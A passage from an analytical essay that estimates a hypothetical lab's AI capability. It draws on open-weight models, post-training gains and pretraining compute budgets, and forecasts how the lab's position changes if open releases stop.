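The analysts begin with what those chips can run. Willison notes that a version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash with 304 billion parameters takes up 167 gigabytes, or about 0.55 bytes per parameter. If a lab can compress other models as tightly, the best choice for different amounts of hardware is roughly:

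| Hardware | Best open-weight model that fits | Size of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip | Qwen3.8 27B | 15 GB | 20 |
| 8 chips | Tencent Hy4 (774 billion parameters) | 430 GB | 35 |
| 32 chips | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,540 GB | 46 |

The weights of K3.1 Pro would fit on 20 chips, but a lab needs spare memory for the text the model is working on. If Lab X used 32 chips per copy to allow for this, it could run about 150 copies. Its capability is therefore at least 46 on the index, if it has engineers who can set up the software.

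Next the analysts add a range for Lab X's own post-training. The low end is zero, because Lab X could go back to the original model if post-training made it worse. The high end might be seven points, about what Thomson's developer added to Qwen, although that gain was measured on different tests. That gives a present capability of 46 to 53. Lab X might gain much more in a speciality such as hacking, so the analysts should estimate any dangerous skill separately.

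Then they ask what Lab X could pretrain itself. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, 5,000 chips could perform

5,000 × 343 trillion × 15.6 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in 180 days. If half goes on experiments, 1.3 × 10²⁵ remains for the final run. That is enough to pretrain a model like V4-Pro or Inkling. Pretraining one with K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, as many as V4-Pro had, would take 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Lab X probably couldn't match it in that time.

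Lab X's compute budget is consistent with a wide range of model quality. Inkling scores 12 and took nearly as much compute as that whole budget. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scores 33 and would have needed only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining if DeepSeek used as many tokens as for V4-Flash. Without evidence of Lab X's skill, the analysts might put its independent capability between 10 and 33. They should also leave a small chance of a higher score in case Lab X has found a much more efficient method, as SSI's investors hope SSI will.

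If Lab X then demonstrated a model that scored 50, the score would not be surprising, and it would not show that the lab could build such a model alone. Someone using the basic inference would attribute the score to 5,000 chips and remarkable skill.

### If new open releases stop

If developers stopped publishing weights, Lab X would still have K3.1 Pro, so its present capability wouldn't drop. But that capability would no longer rise with each new release, and Lab X would fall further behind the frontier.

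Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind the frontier, which is within the range of published estimates. Suppose also that Lab X's post-training advances a model by up to two months, and that the models it could pretrain itself stay 24 months behind the frontier.

| Months behind the frontier | When releases stop | 1 year later | 2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last open-weight model | 6 | 18 | 30 |
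| The same model with Lab X's post-training | 4 to 6 | 16 to 18 | 28 to 30 |
| Lab X's own pretrained model | 24 | 24 | 24 |

For the first year and a half after the stop, Lab X does best with the model it downloaded. Its own models become better between 18 and 20 months after the stop, and from then on its present capability depends on its independent capability. If releases had continued, Lab X could have stayed four to six months behind, and outsiders might never have learned how well it could pretrain. The forecast for Lab X therefore depends mostly on other developers' decisions until the stop, and mostly on Lab X's own skill from about 18 months after it.

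The assumed 24-month lag of Lab X's own models is too short if Lab X also loses access to published designs and to other models' outputs, and too long if it responds by moving more of its staff and chips to pretraining.

A partial stop is more likely than a complete one. FutureSearch mentions a draft Chinese export-control list that would cover the weights of top models, although DeepSeek has said it won't stop publishing. If every Chinese lab did stop, Lab X could still download new American and European models. The best of those in November was Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31. Lab X would gain little general capability from such models until one scored above the 46 Lab X already had, so at first a Chinese stop would affect the lab almost as much as a worldwide one.
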